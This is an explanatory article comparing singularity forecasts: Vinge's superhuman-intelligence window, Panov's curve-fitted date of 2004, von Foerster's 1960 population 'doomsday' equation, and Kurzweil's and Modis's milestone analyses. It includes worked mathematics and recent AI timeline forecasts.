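# The "Vinge–Panov singularity": Alexander Panov's date compared with those of Vinge, von Foerster and Kurzweil

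## What Vinge and Panov each meant by a singularity, and how their names were joined

The "Vinge–Panov singularity" is an informal label for the idea that human history will reach a break in the early twenty-first century, and that two unrelated lines of thought point to it. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote prize-winning science fiction, argued in 1993 that technology would soon create minds more intelligent than ours, and that nobody could foresee what would follow. Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University who also writes on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, listed 19 turning points in the history of life and civilisation. He found that the gaps between them shrink at a roughly steady rate, and calculated that they would reach zero in 2004, give or take 15 years.

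Vinge and Panov used "singularity" for different things. Vinge's *technological singularity* is an event in which intelligence greater than human appears and the future becomes unpredictable to us. Panov's is a *mathematical singularity*, the value at which a formula stops giving a finite answer, as k/x does when x is 0. If the formula describes acceleration through time, that value is a calendar year, called the *singularity date* and written t*. A forecast of an event can come true or fail, but nothing in particular has to happen at a singularity date, which only marks where a fitted curve stops giving a finite value.

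### Why only some growth has an end date

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage each year. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 50 years reaches 2 after 50 years, 4 after 100 and about a million after 1,000. The formula gives a finite value for every future date.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets bigger. For example, the formula 100/(100 − t), where t is the number of years elapsed, also starts at 1 and reaches 2 in year 50. But the next doubling takes 25 years, the one after that 12.5, then 6.25. Any number of these doubling times adds up to less than 100 years, so the quantity doubles an unlimited number of times before year 100. In year 100 the formula becomes 100 divided by 0, which has no value.

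| Year | Exponential (doubles every 50 years) | Hyperbolic, 100/(100 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 99 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 100 | 4 | no value |

Exponential and hyperbolic growth differ in the strength of their feedback. The yearly increase is proportional to the quantity's size in exponential growth and to the square of its size in hyperbolic growth. In the example, the hyperbolic quantity grows by 1% a year when it is at 1, 2% a year at 2, and 10% a year at 10.

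For the first half-century the two curves are hard to tell apart, and writers on this subject often call both "exponential". Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar who applies mathematics to history, objects to this in *Сингулярность XXI века в контексте Большой истории* ("The twenty-first-century singularity in the context of Big History", 2018), because an exponential function has no singularity, whereas y = k/x does. Anyone who derives an end date from a curve therefore needs a hyperbola, or something like it. Since no population or rate of invention can become infinite, the real quantity has to leave the curve before t*, and the formula doesn't describe what happens then.

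### Vinge's argument

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Having several routes made Vinge more confident that superhuman intelligence would arrive. Amplifying human minds seemed easier to him than creating artificial intelligence, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind.

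Vinge argued that progress would speed up once minds greater than ours drove it, and that those minds could design still more intelligent ones on a still shorter time scale. The British mathematician I. J. Good had described this loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Vinge compared the size of the jump to the gap between animals and humans. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals.

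That gap makes the future unpredictable, because if the beings who shape the world think in ways we cannot model, then, as Vinge put it, "our models must be discarded". He believed science-fiction writers had felt this first. They could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into something unknowable in the near future.

Vinge knew that the word had been used before. In the 1950s John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, had talked with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam about technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, and insisted that for him the essence of the singularity was superhuman intellect. He called what would follow an "exponential runaway". Exponential growth has no mathematical singularity,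 so he was probably not thinking of a point where a formula breaks down.

Vinge based his forecast "largely" on the steady improvement of computer hardware over a few decades, for which he cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, and did not fit a curve to history. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because the writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, Vinge gave specific dates, saying that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He attached no probability to this range and showed no calculation behind it.

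The uncertainty about hardware was larger than the window suggests. Vinge reported on a 1992 workshop at which most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Some thought the largest machines of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally supposed, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If those doubters were right, Vinge wrote, we might never see a singularity, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work.

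### The window in December 2026

The computing power used for AI kept growing. Alexey Turchin, a Moscow researcher on catastrophic risks, cites an OpenAI analysis in which the computing power used to train the largest neural networks increased 300,000-fold after 2012. In *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, Turchin (2021) attributes the growth in available hardware to specialised chips, machines that combine many chips, and larger research budgets. Vinge's trend therefore continued, though partly because people spent far more money on computing.

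Vinge's "within thirty years" ran out in 2023 with no runaway. His outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed, and well-informed forecasters now expect something close to the event he described before then. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its estimates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, which is narrower than what Vinge described. Their "top-expert-dominating AI", a system better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, is closer to his idea, and they give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

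Their main evidence bears directly on Vinge's loop. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and had guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 at less than 4%. They posted the update in haste and allow that the modelling may contain errors, but others have also underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters (people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events), the general public and AI experts had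 all expected too little progress, while leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much.

If these forecasts hold, Vinge's window will prove correct by a margin of some years. Vinge thought that no government could stop the process, because the military and economic advantage of each advance was too great. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues make their dates conditional on there being no slowdown, and urge the industry to pause. Neither they nor Vinge used a list of turning points reaching back to the origin of life.

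### Panov's end point

Panov first presented his calculation at a Moscow astronomy seminar in November 2003. The English version, *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (Panov, 2005), is about the origin of life. In it, Panov estimated how long chemistry had to run before the first living things appeared. He extended his series of turning points, which he calls *phase transitions* or biospheric revolutions, backwards and arrived at five to seven billion years. Only a small fraction of that time was available on the early Earth, so he proposed that the chemistry had begun on older planets and spread through the Galaxy.

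The singularity date was one of three numbers that came out of the fit. Panov called it the "singularity of the evolution" and concluded from it only that humanity lives near the end of a four-billion-year cycle of steadily shortening phases. He did not say what would end the cycle or what would follow. He wrote that the formula describes observed facts, is not a theory of evolution, and should not be used for serious prediction of the far future. He referred readers to the Australian economist Graeme Snooks for a theory of why life and technology accelerate. Panov's argument does not involve thinking machines. The last item on his list is the information revolution of 1950, which he defined by the kind of work that most people in industrial countries do.

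Sergey Dobrolyubov, a Russian writer on social evolution, distinguishes two uses of "singularity" in *Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition to the New Phase* (2019). The mathematical use refers to a function whose value goes to infinity, while the metaphorical use refers to a state in which the properties of a process become indefinite, as with a black hole. People who use the metaphor care more about the nature of the event than about its timing. Vinge's singularity is a metaphor in this sense, but he still gave a range of dates for it, which makes it tempting to compare that range with Panov's year.

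Akop Nazaretyan, a Russian scholar of long-run history, holds that independent calculations agree on a mid-century singularity, but he treated what event a curve like Panov's might point to as an open question. In *Середина XXI века* ("The middle of the twenty-first century", 2013), he set out three possibilities: civilisation collapses, it stays for a while at the highest complexity it can sustain, or mind, by then probably superhuman, becomes a force on a cosmic scale. The curve is equally compatible with all three, but only the last resembles Vinge's event.

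### The joint names

Most of the compound names in the literature leave Vinge out. Panov wrote in 2005 that his result confirmed earlier calculations "now called the Snooks-Panov Algorithm", without saying who called them that. Snooks is included because he had already proposed a similar rate of acceleration. Dobrolyubov reports that Russian scholars know the curve as the "Snooks–Panov vertical", citing Panov and Nazaretyan. The "vertical" is the last stretch of the graph, where the rate of change rises almost straight up.

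The third name attached to the singularity is that of Igor Diakonov (1915–1999), a historian who divided the human past into eight phases, each shorter than the last. Panov credits him with seeing, in 1994, that this pattern implies a "singularity of history" in the near future. For this reason, *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, a set of slides by Korotayev from about 2017, has the heading "Panov–Diakonov singularity" (in Russian) above the year 2004. The same slides give 2064 as the singularity date for human history alone.

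Vinge's name was joined to Diakonov's in 2012, in a philosophy journal of Tomsk State University. The title of the article, Izmailov and Poizner (2012), *Сложность социальных связей и сингулярность Дьякова–Винджа*, means "The complexity of social ties and the Dyakov–Vinge singularity". "Dyakov" is a misprint for Diakonov, whose name is correct in the body of the article. Izmailov and Poizner credit Diakonov with the date 2064 and give 2030 as the year for Vinge's superhuman intelligence. Panov says that Diakonov never explicitly estimated the rate of acceleration, so 2064 is probably a later calculation from Diakonov's phases. The year 2030 is the latest in the range Vinge gave, not his best guess.

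Izmailov and Poizner use the pairing to continue past the end of the historian's curve. They start from a loop that other scholars had proposed to explain the acceleration, in which a larger population has more inventors, who improve the technology that keeps people alive, which allows the population to grow further. But the loop is weakening. Birth rates fall as more women learn to read, and the share of literate people cannot rise above 100%. Science cannot keep growing exponentially either, since every person on Earth would eventually have to be a scientist. When the population stops growing, the supply of new inventors stops growing too, and technical progress slows.

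If machines like those Vinge described use fewer resources than human inventors, they can make up the shortfall and keep knowledge growing while the population stays constant. At first people would still set the goals, choose among the solutions AI offers, and correct course. They would gradually hand over more of this supervision, until AI could set goals almost as well as a human. The authors see this as the end of one great cycle of evolution, which began with life four billion years ago, and the start of another. They expect cultural complexity to fall at an accelerating rate if the machines arrive late, perhaps because the machines consume too many resources.

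This ingenious repair changes Vinge's idea a good deal. He feared a runaway beyond human control, whereas Izmailov and Poizner want a new source of progress because they expect it to stall otherwise. They offer the scheme as a set of hypotheses and let an imagined sceptic ask whether a computer could ever have the intuition that setting goals requires. They do not derive either date from the other, and their argument would be much the same if the dates were ten or sixty years apart instead of 34.

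Turchin connects the two ideas more closely, though he doesn't use a compound name. Among his reasons for thinking that dangerous AI could arrive before 2030, he lists the hyperbolic curves of long-run history, which in his reading converge around 2025–2030, and adds in brackets "the technological singularity". He thus uses Vinge's term for the point where a curve like Panov's ends. The name "Vinge–Panov" implies the same identification. It has no known coiner and, unlike the "Snooks–Panov vertical", is not an established term in the literature.

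## How Panov calculated his date

Panov came to the subject through the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which he took up in 2002. In *А. П. Назаретян и универсальная эволюция* ("A. P. Nazaretyan and universal evolution"), an obituary of his colleague, Panov (2019) recalls being stunned by Nazaretyan's 2001 book on the crises of civilisation. He took the signs he used to recognise a phase transition from Nazaretyan.

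### Choosing the transitions

Nazaretyan proposed one mechanism for progress in both nature and society. A living system survives by drawing on its surroundings, but in time it degrades them. The system then either breaks down or reorganises around something that already existed but had not mattered much. For example, in the oxygen crisis, number 1 on Panov's list, cyanobacteria released oxygen into the air, which poisoned the microbes that then dominated the planet, and organisms that could live with oxygen took over. Each solution also causes problems later. According to Panov, farming saved late Stone Age hunters from dying out, but led to a severe agrarian crisis at the end of the Middle Ages.

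Number 4, the rise of the mammals after the dinosaurs died out, does not fit this pattern. The usual explanation for the extinction is an asteroid, so life did not bring that crisis on itself.

Panov took his dates for the biological transitions from the literature on fossils, including a textbook on vertebrates and articles in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Most of the dates for early humans come from *The Cambridge Encyclopedia of Human Evolution*. For later human history, he followed the periods defined by Diakonov and by Sergei Kapitza, a physicist who modelled population growth. Both men had concluded that history speeds up, so their periods may have had some acceleration built into them.

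Panov admitted that no exact method exists for selecting the transitions, and he called the list a hypothesis and a proposal for discussion. In a Russian article of the same year, he said that the main difficulty is the lack of any definition, independent of expert opinion, of what makes one phase qualitatively different from the next. Oleg Trubitsyn, a philosopher at Novosibirsk State University, quotes this passage in *Критика обоснования ускорения истории* ("A critique of the case for the acceleration of history", 2023).

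Panov was less worried about the exact dates. He allowed each one to move by up to 30% of its distance from the present, which is about 170 million years for the Cambrian explosion and 16 years for the information revolution.

### From the list to a date

Panov's formula for the series is

t_n = t* − T/α^n

Here n is the number of the transition, t_n is its date, t* is the singularity date, α is the acceleration factor and T is the length of the whole process. The term T/α^n is the time left before t* when transition n happens. At the origin of life, n is 0 and the time left is T. Each later transition divides the time left by α.

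Taking logarithms to base 10 (written lg) turns the formula into

lg(t* − t_n) = lg T − n lg α

Each successive transition lowers the left-hand side by the same amount, lg α, so a perfect series forms a straight line when the logarithm of the time left is plotted against n. The slope of the line gives α, and its height at n = 0 gives T. The right value of t* is the one that puts the points closest to a straight line, because a wrong date bends the recent end of the plot, where a few decades make a visible difference.

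Panov fitted all three values together and obtained α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15. The acceleration factor agreed with the values proposed earlier by Snooks (3) and Kapitza (2.5 to 3). He did not explain how he derived the two margins of error.

The formula can be checked against each event on Panov's list by setting T at four billion years, the age of life on that list, as Korotayev does in his slides. The last column of the table gives the predicted time left until t* at each transition if α is 2.67 and t* is 2004.

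| n | Phase transition | Years before 2004, Panov's list | Years before 2004, formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Origin of life | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| 1 | Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 2 | Cambrian explosion: modern animal groups appear | 570 million | 561 million |
| 3 | Reptiles come to dominate the land | 235 million | 210 million |
| 4 | Mammals replace the dinosaurs | 66 million | 79 million |
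| 5 | Apes diversify | 24 million | 29 million |
| 6 | The human line separates from the other apes | 4–5 million | 11 million |
| 7 | First stone tools | 1.5–2 million | 4.1 million |
| 8 | Fire, *Homo erectus* | 700,000 | 1.5 million |
| 9 | Standardised, symmetrical stone tools | 400,000 | 580,000 |
| 10 | Neanderthal culture: fine tools, burial of the dead | 100,000–150,000 | 217,000 |
| 11 | Modern humans: spears, snares, art | 40,000 | 81,000 |
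| 12 | Farming | 9,000–12,000 | 30,000 |
| 13 | States and writing (4000–3000 BC) | 5,000–6,000 | 11,400 |
| 14 | Iron Age empires, new thinkers such as Socrates and Buddha (750 BC) | 2,750 | 4,300 |
| 15 | Middle Ages begin (AD 500) | 1,504 | 1,600 |
| 16 | Printing, manufacture (1500) | 504 | 600 |
| 17 | Steam and electricity (1830) | 174 | 225 |
| 18 | Information revolution (1950) | 54 | 84 |

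For the information revolution, transition 18, α^18 is about 47.6 million, and four billion years divided by that is 84 years. This puts the transition in 1920, 84 years before t*, but Panov dates it to 1950, only 54 years before t*. The calculation is further off for some earlier events. It puts the start of farming 30,000 years ago, about three times as long ago as it actually began.

Part of the mismatch comes from fixing T at four billion years. Panov left T free and did not publish the value he found, but we can estimate it from his work on the origin of life. There he extended the fitted line back by one transition and got 5.5 billion years for prebiological chemistry, which implies a T of roughly 3.3 billion. With that value, the information revolution should have come 69 years before t*, which is closer. Farming should have come 25,000 years ago, which is still more than twice Panov's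 figure and far outside his 30% allowance.

Such misses look small on Panov's graph because the time left runs from 54 years to four billion, almost eight powers of ten. If the formula is wrong by a factor of two for an event, that event sits off the line by only about 4% of the graph's height. The graph is good evidence that the intervals on this list shrink at a roughly constant rate over the long run, but the formula predicts the dates of individual events poorly.

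### Why the series is a hyperbola

The formula contains a power of α, so the time left before the singularity falls exponentially with the number of transitions, and Panov wrote of an "exponential scale of time". But because the transitions are not evenly spaced in time, the same series plotted against calendar time is a hyperbola.

The interval between one transition and the next is the time left at the first minus the time left at the second:

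t_(n+1) − t_n = T/α^n − T/α^(n+1) = (t* − t_n)(1 − 1/α)

With α at 2.67, the factor 1 − 1/α is about 0.63, so each phase lasts about 63% of the time remaining before t* when it starts. A phase that starts 1,000 years before t* lasts about 630 years, and one that starts 100 years before lasts about 63.

The rate of transitions is one divided by the interval. It has the hyperbolic form C/(t* − t) per year, where C is about 1.6 and t is the year in which the phase starts.

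Korotayev (2018) reports in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* that Panov himself plotted the number of transitions per year against time, which made the hyperbola much easier to recognise than in Kurzweil's graphs of the time to the next event. Korotayev later fitted a hyperbola directly to Panov's Russian list and got a date of 2027.

### The other dates: 2015 and 2064

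That Russian list has one more transition than the English one. Korotayev notes that Panov added a 19th, the collapse of the Communist bloc and the globalisation of information in 1991. The expected end of the series also moved. Trubitsyn quotes the Russian article as placing it around 2015, give or take 15 years. Javier Belda, in a Spanish article on Panov's ideas, reports 2015 with a margin of 15 to 20 years.

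The extra transition probably explains most of this shift. If α is 2.67, the time from 1950 to the end of the series must be 2.67 times the time from 1991 to the end. Since 1950 and 1991 are 41 years apart, the series must end in about 2015. An end in 2004 would make the ratio more than four (54 years to 13). The Russian list also differs slightly in several older dates, but these affect t* much less. Panov kept using 2004 in his later English work.

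The date of 2064 comes from human history alone. Izmailov and Poizner credit it to Diakonov, but they cite a book Panov published in 2008, and Korotayev's slides show the date under Panov's formula, as the result for history from the Middle Palaeolithic (the age of the Neanderthals) onwards.

Panov is much more likely than Diakonov to have calculated the date, because the formula requires a value for α, which Diakonov did not explicitly estimate. Korotayev also reports that Panov showed a separate graph for human history at the Moscow seminar in November 2003 and left it out of his printed work. Most plausibly, Panov applied his formula to Diakonov's periods, and others then attached Diakonov's name to the result. Leaving out the earlier history of life moves the end of the series by 60 years, four times the margin Panov gave for 2004.

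### What Panov took the result to mean

Taken literally, the formula requires more transitions after the last one on the English list. With T at four billion years, they fall in 1972, 1992, 1999 and 2002, with infinitely many more before the end of 2004. The pattern had to break, because changes on the scale of farming or the steam engine can't happen every few months.

Panov accepted this from the start because he regarded the formula as a description, not a theory. Panov (2015) calls the singularity "only a mathematical artifact" in *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*. But he inferred that a rule which had held for four billion years must give way to another. Since each transition resolves a crisis, and the transitions crowd together near t*, he described the singularity as "a crisis of crises". According to Belda, Panov held that his analysis ruled out further acceleration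 but could not predict what path history would take instead.

By 2015 Panov described the singularity as a period, roughly the first half of the twenty-first century, in which the laws of evolution change, rather than as a single point in time. This is a more sensible reading of a fitted curve, but it is harder to test. The range around 2004 ended in 2019, whereas the change could now occur at any time up to 2050, and Panov named no measurement that would show whether it had happened.

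In the same paper Panov cited Vinge in support, describing the technological singularity as based on "arguments like scale-invariance", but Vinge's essay contains no such argument. A series is scale-invariant if any stretch of it is an enlarged or reduced copy of any other, as in Panov's own list.

Panov also did not expect machines to bring about the singularity. In his slides *Перспективы искусственного интеллекта и теорема Пенроуза* ("The prospects for artificial intelligence and Penrose's theorem"), Panov (2018) asked whether a technological singularity threatens us and concluded that nothing yet pointed to strong AI being possible in the foreseeable future. That judgement now looks much less plausible, given the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues.

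He expected science to slow down instead. He took the idea of an "information crisis" from the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, who had predicted in 1963 that the exponential growth of science would end between 1990 and 2030. Panov estimated that the numbers of scientists, publications and discoveries doubled every 10 to 15 years, a rate no society could sustain for long. Each new problem also tends to cost more to solve than the last, and he cited the United States' cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1993. As discoveries become rarer, the public loses interest and governments cut funding, which makes discoveries rarer still. He thought this loop could run so fast that many of those involved would not understand what was happening.

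Ethical objections, such as those to human cloning, would add to the pressure, and so might a belief that science had run out of things to discover. Panov saw no serious grounds for that belief but thought it could still do damage. He expected science to survive in a reduced role while another way of gaining knowledge became dominant, much as science had once taken over from philosophy and religion.

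The argument depends on research becoming more expensive, so it is weaker if machines can do the work cheaply. Panov counted computer simulation and data processing among the new methods, but judged that they had not stopped costs from rising. He did not consider a machine that could replace the researcher, which Izmailov and Poizner proposed as a remedy for the same crisis.

Panov called the period after the singularity the "post-singular" phase, and his interest in it goes back to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. A civilisation like ours spends only a few decades sending signals before it reaches its singularity, so we have almost no chance of detecting one at that stage, and any we do detect must have survived its singularity. He therefore asked what a civilisation would need to survive, and named restraints on violence and consumption, planet-wide cooperation, and a concern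 for the environment strong enough to work as a social instinct.

Panov doubted that expansion into space could relieve the pressure in time. Civilisations that survived would have to live within the resources of their own planet for a long time, and might turn to messages from other civilisations as a new source of knowledge. Little of this follows from the fitted curve, and Panov warned that conclusions from the accelerating phase might not hold after it. He claimed only that if post-singular civilisations exist, they must have developed such restraints quickly enough. He considered it unknown whether ours would.

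## How von Foerster, Kurzweil, Modis and Snooks reached their conclusions

Panov's date depends on which events count as turning points. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, calculated a singularity date from the number of people alive, which is much easier to define. He and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published it in the journal *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026".

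### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

Biologists usually assumed that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded. This produces an S-shaped curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes quite well. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought humans might be different because they communicate, and so can form larger and larger coalitions until humanity acts almost like a single player in a game against nature. More people might then mean better living conditions and faster growth.

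They therefore let the growth rate rise with the size of the population, N:

growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

Here a and k are constants to find from the data. The solution is

N = K/(t* − t)^k

which is an ordinary hyperbola if k is 1. The authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy one another, and looked for the values that fitted best. They got

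N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent was 0.990 ± 0.009 and the singularity date was 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November. The choice of the 13th was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The stated margin runs from mid-2021 to mid-2032.

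A population on this curve always doubles in about half the time left before t*. Its doubling time falls from about 30 years in 1960 to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, 2026).

To test how well such a date could be known in advance, the authors calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday from the evidence of their own day. They found that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about ten years. These margins shrank as the time left did. Ten years was about 15% of the time left in 1960, and Napoleon's 30 years was about 14% of the time left in his day.

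Von Foerster was addressing the argument over population control. He did not expect an infinite number of people, as Time magazine told its readers when the paper appeared. Pessimists feared famine, but the paper argued that technology had always kept up with the demand for food. It predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level, which would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family.

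### Why population might follow a hyperbola

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He replaced von Foerster's coalitions with inventors and made two assumptions.

First, each person has some chance of inventing something useful, and everyone can use the result, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Second, before modern times, better technology increased the population rather than living standards, because the population grew until food per person fell back to subsistence. The growth rate of population was therefore proportional to the growth rate of technology.

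Together these make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself. If p is the population and c is a constant,

dp/dt = c × p²

and the solution is p = 1/(c(t* − t)), a hyperbola.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from each other. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have been more advanced when Europeans reconnected them after 1500. The order was as he predicted: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania. This is suggestive, but it compares only a few regions, which also differed in their crops and animals.

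The Russian researcher Sergey Tsirel objects that inventions have never come at a steady rate per person. Most came from a few places in exceptional periods, such as ancient Greece, Song China and Renaissance Italy, while huge regions produced very few. Kremer's first assumption can therefore hold only as an average over long periods.

The second assumption fails when people become rich enough to choose smaller families. Kremer included this in a fuller version of his model, in which population growth eventually falls as income rises. So the theory that best explains the hyperbola also gives a reason for it to end before t*.

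### How population left the curve

World population growth peaked at 2.3% a year in 1963, three years after the paper came out, according to Our World in Data's *Population Growth*. By 2023 it had fallen to 0.9%, while the formula gives more than 25% for that year.

In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev (2025) dates the break to the early 1970s. He uses a simplified formula, 215,000/(2027 − t), which gives the population in millions. The table compares both formulas with the actual figures.

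| Year | Actual population | 1960 formula | Simplified formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 595 million | 580 million | 657 million |
| 1805 | 1 billion | 0.85 billion | 0.97 billion |
| 1927 | 2 billion | 1.9 billion | 2.15 billion |
| 1987 | 5 billion | 4.7 billion | 5.4 billion |
| 2020 | under 8 billion | 26.6 billion | 30.7 billion |

Others date the failure about twenty years later. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter only around 1993, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994. Both dates can be right, because the slowdown in growth did not show in the total population for two decades. Population had grown faster in the 1960s than the 1960 formula required, so when growth slowed, the formula's curve did not catch up until the 1990s.

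When 13 November 2026 arrived, the world had about 8.3 billion people, a figure from DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Press coverage treated the date as a curiosity and noted that many countries now worry about falling birth rates. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that the world's population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

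Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the formula but a little unfair to the paper, which ended by urging people to do so. Women now have 2.3 children on average, close to what the authors wanted. The authors wrongly expected this to be extraordinarily difficult.

### Kurzweil's two dates

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, measured the price of computing. In a 2001 essay, he set out his "law of accelerating returns", under which technological progress speeds up because people use each generation of tools to build the next. When one technology reaches its limits, another takes over. In computing, electromechanical machines gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally chips. Kurzweil argued that these replacements keep overall growth exponential, and that the growth rate itself slowly rises.

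In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he derived the year 2045 in three steps:

1. A human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform about 10^26.
2. If the price of computing keeps falling as it has, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s.
3. The world will then spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000. The machines built in a single year will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

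Kurzweil called this point the Singularity because he expected such an increase to transform human life. The curve has no special feature in 2045. He expected new machines to match the capacity of all human brains as early as the 2030s, but did not think that would be a profound enough change. If he had chosen a multiple smaller than a billion, his date would have been earlier.

Kurzweil's date is not very sensitive to his estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain is a thousand times more powerful than he thought, machines need only ten more doublings to match it, which would take about a decade at one doubling a year. His step from calculations per second to intelligence is weaker, since a fast computer isn't intelligent without the right software.

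His other date, 2029, is for human-level AI. He predicted that a machine would by then pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person through conversation. He gave this date in 1999, and in 2002 he made a public bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Kurzweil expected scientists to develop much of the software by studying in detail how the brain works. Today's language models learned mainly from text, so his date has held up better than his proposed method.

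He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) and repeated them in interviews about the book. He now puts more emphasis on people merging with machines. He expects microscopic robots to connect our brains to computers in the cloud in the 2030s, and this to expand human intelligence about a millionfold by 2045. The forecasts of Lifland and colleagues, described earlier, make 2029 look cautious for human-level AI, but they have little bearing on brain implants, which also depend on progress in medicine and on people's willingness to have them.

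### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

Kurzweil's best-known chart seems to be another source for 2045. It plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, with time before the present on one axis and time until the next milestone on the other. The points fall close to a straight line when both scales are logarithmic.

The chart cannot give a future date because its time axis stops at the present. If we took the straight line literally, the gaps between milestones would shrink to nothing today, and on the same chart drawn in 1900 with the same kind of line, they would have shrunk to nothing in 1900. Getting an end date requires treating t* as unknown and finding the value that fits best, as Panov did.

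Kurzweil never did this, as Korotayev points out. A few pages after the chart, his book correctly explains what a mathematical singularity is, but he did not connect the idea with his milestones and kept calling their acceleration exponential. Nazaretyan was therefore mistaken to list Kurzweil among those who had extrapolated the curve of evolution to the middle of this century. Korotayev later fitted a hyperbola to one of Kurzweil's lists and got a singularity date of 2029.

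### Modis's list and the case for a slowdown

That list came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster in Geneva, who drew the opposite conclusion from it. For a 2002 article, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis collected lists of major events from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. He merged them into 28 milestones, beginning with the Big Bang, which Kurzweil left out. Many milestones combine several events, such as one dated 50 years before 2000 that covers the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik.

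Modis wanted to measure how fast the world becomes more complex. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all his milestones were equally important. The shorter the gap after a milestone, therefore, the more complexity it added. A milestone followed by a gap of 50 years added ten times as much complexity as one followed by a gap of 500 years.

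He then fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the results. The logistic is the S-shaped curve that von Foerster had rejected for human populations. It starts out almost exactly like an exponential, passes an inflection point halfway up, and levels off at a ceiling. Modis preferred the logistic, partly for the quality of the fit and partly for common-sense reasons. Its inflection point fell around 2000, so he concluded that change was already about as fast as it would ever be and would slow from then on.

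The choice between the logistic and exponential curves depends on very little data, because the two differ noticeably only at the latest milestones. A logistic curve falls below the matching exponential by the fraction of its ceiling it has reached, so it is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling and 50% lower at the halfway point. The last four gaps on the list are 314, 125, 50 and 45 years. The first three shrink by a factor of 2.5 each time, and only the last breaks the pattern.

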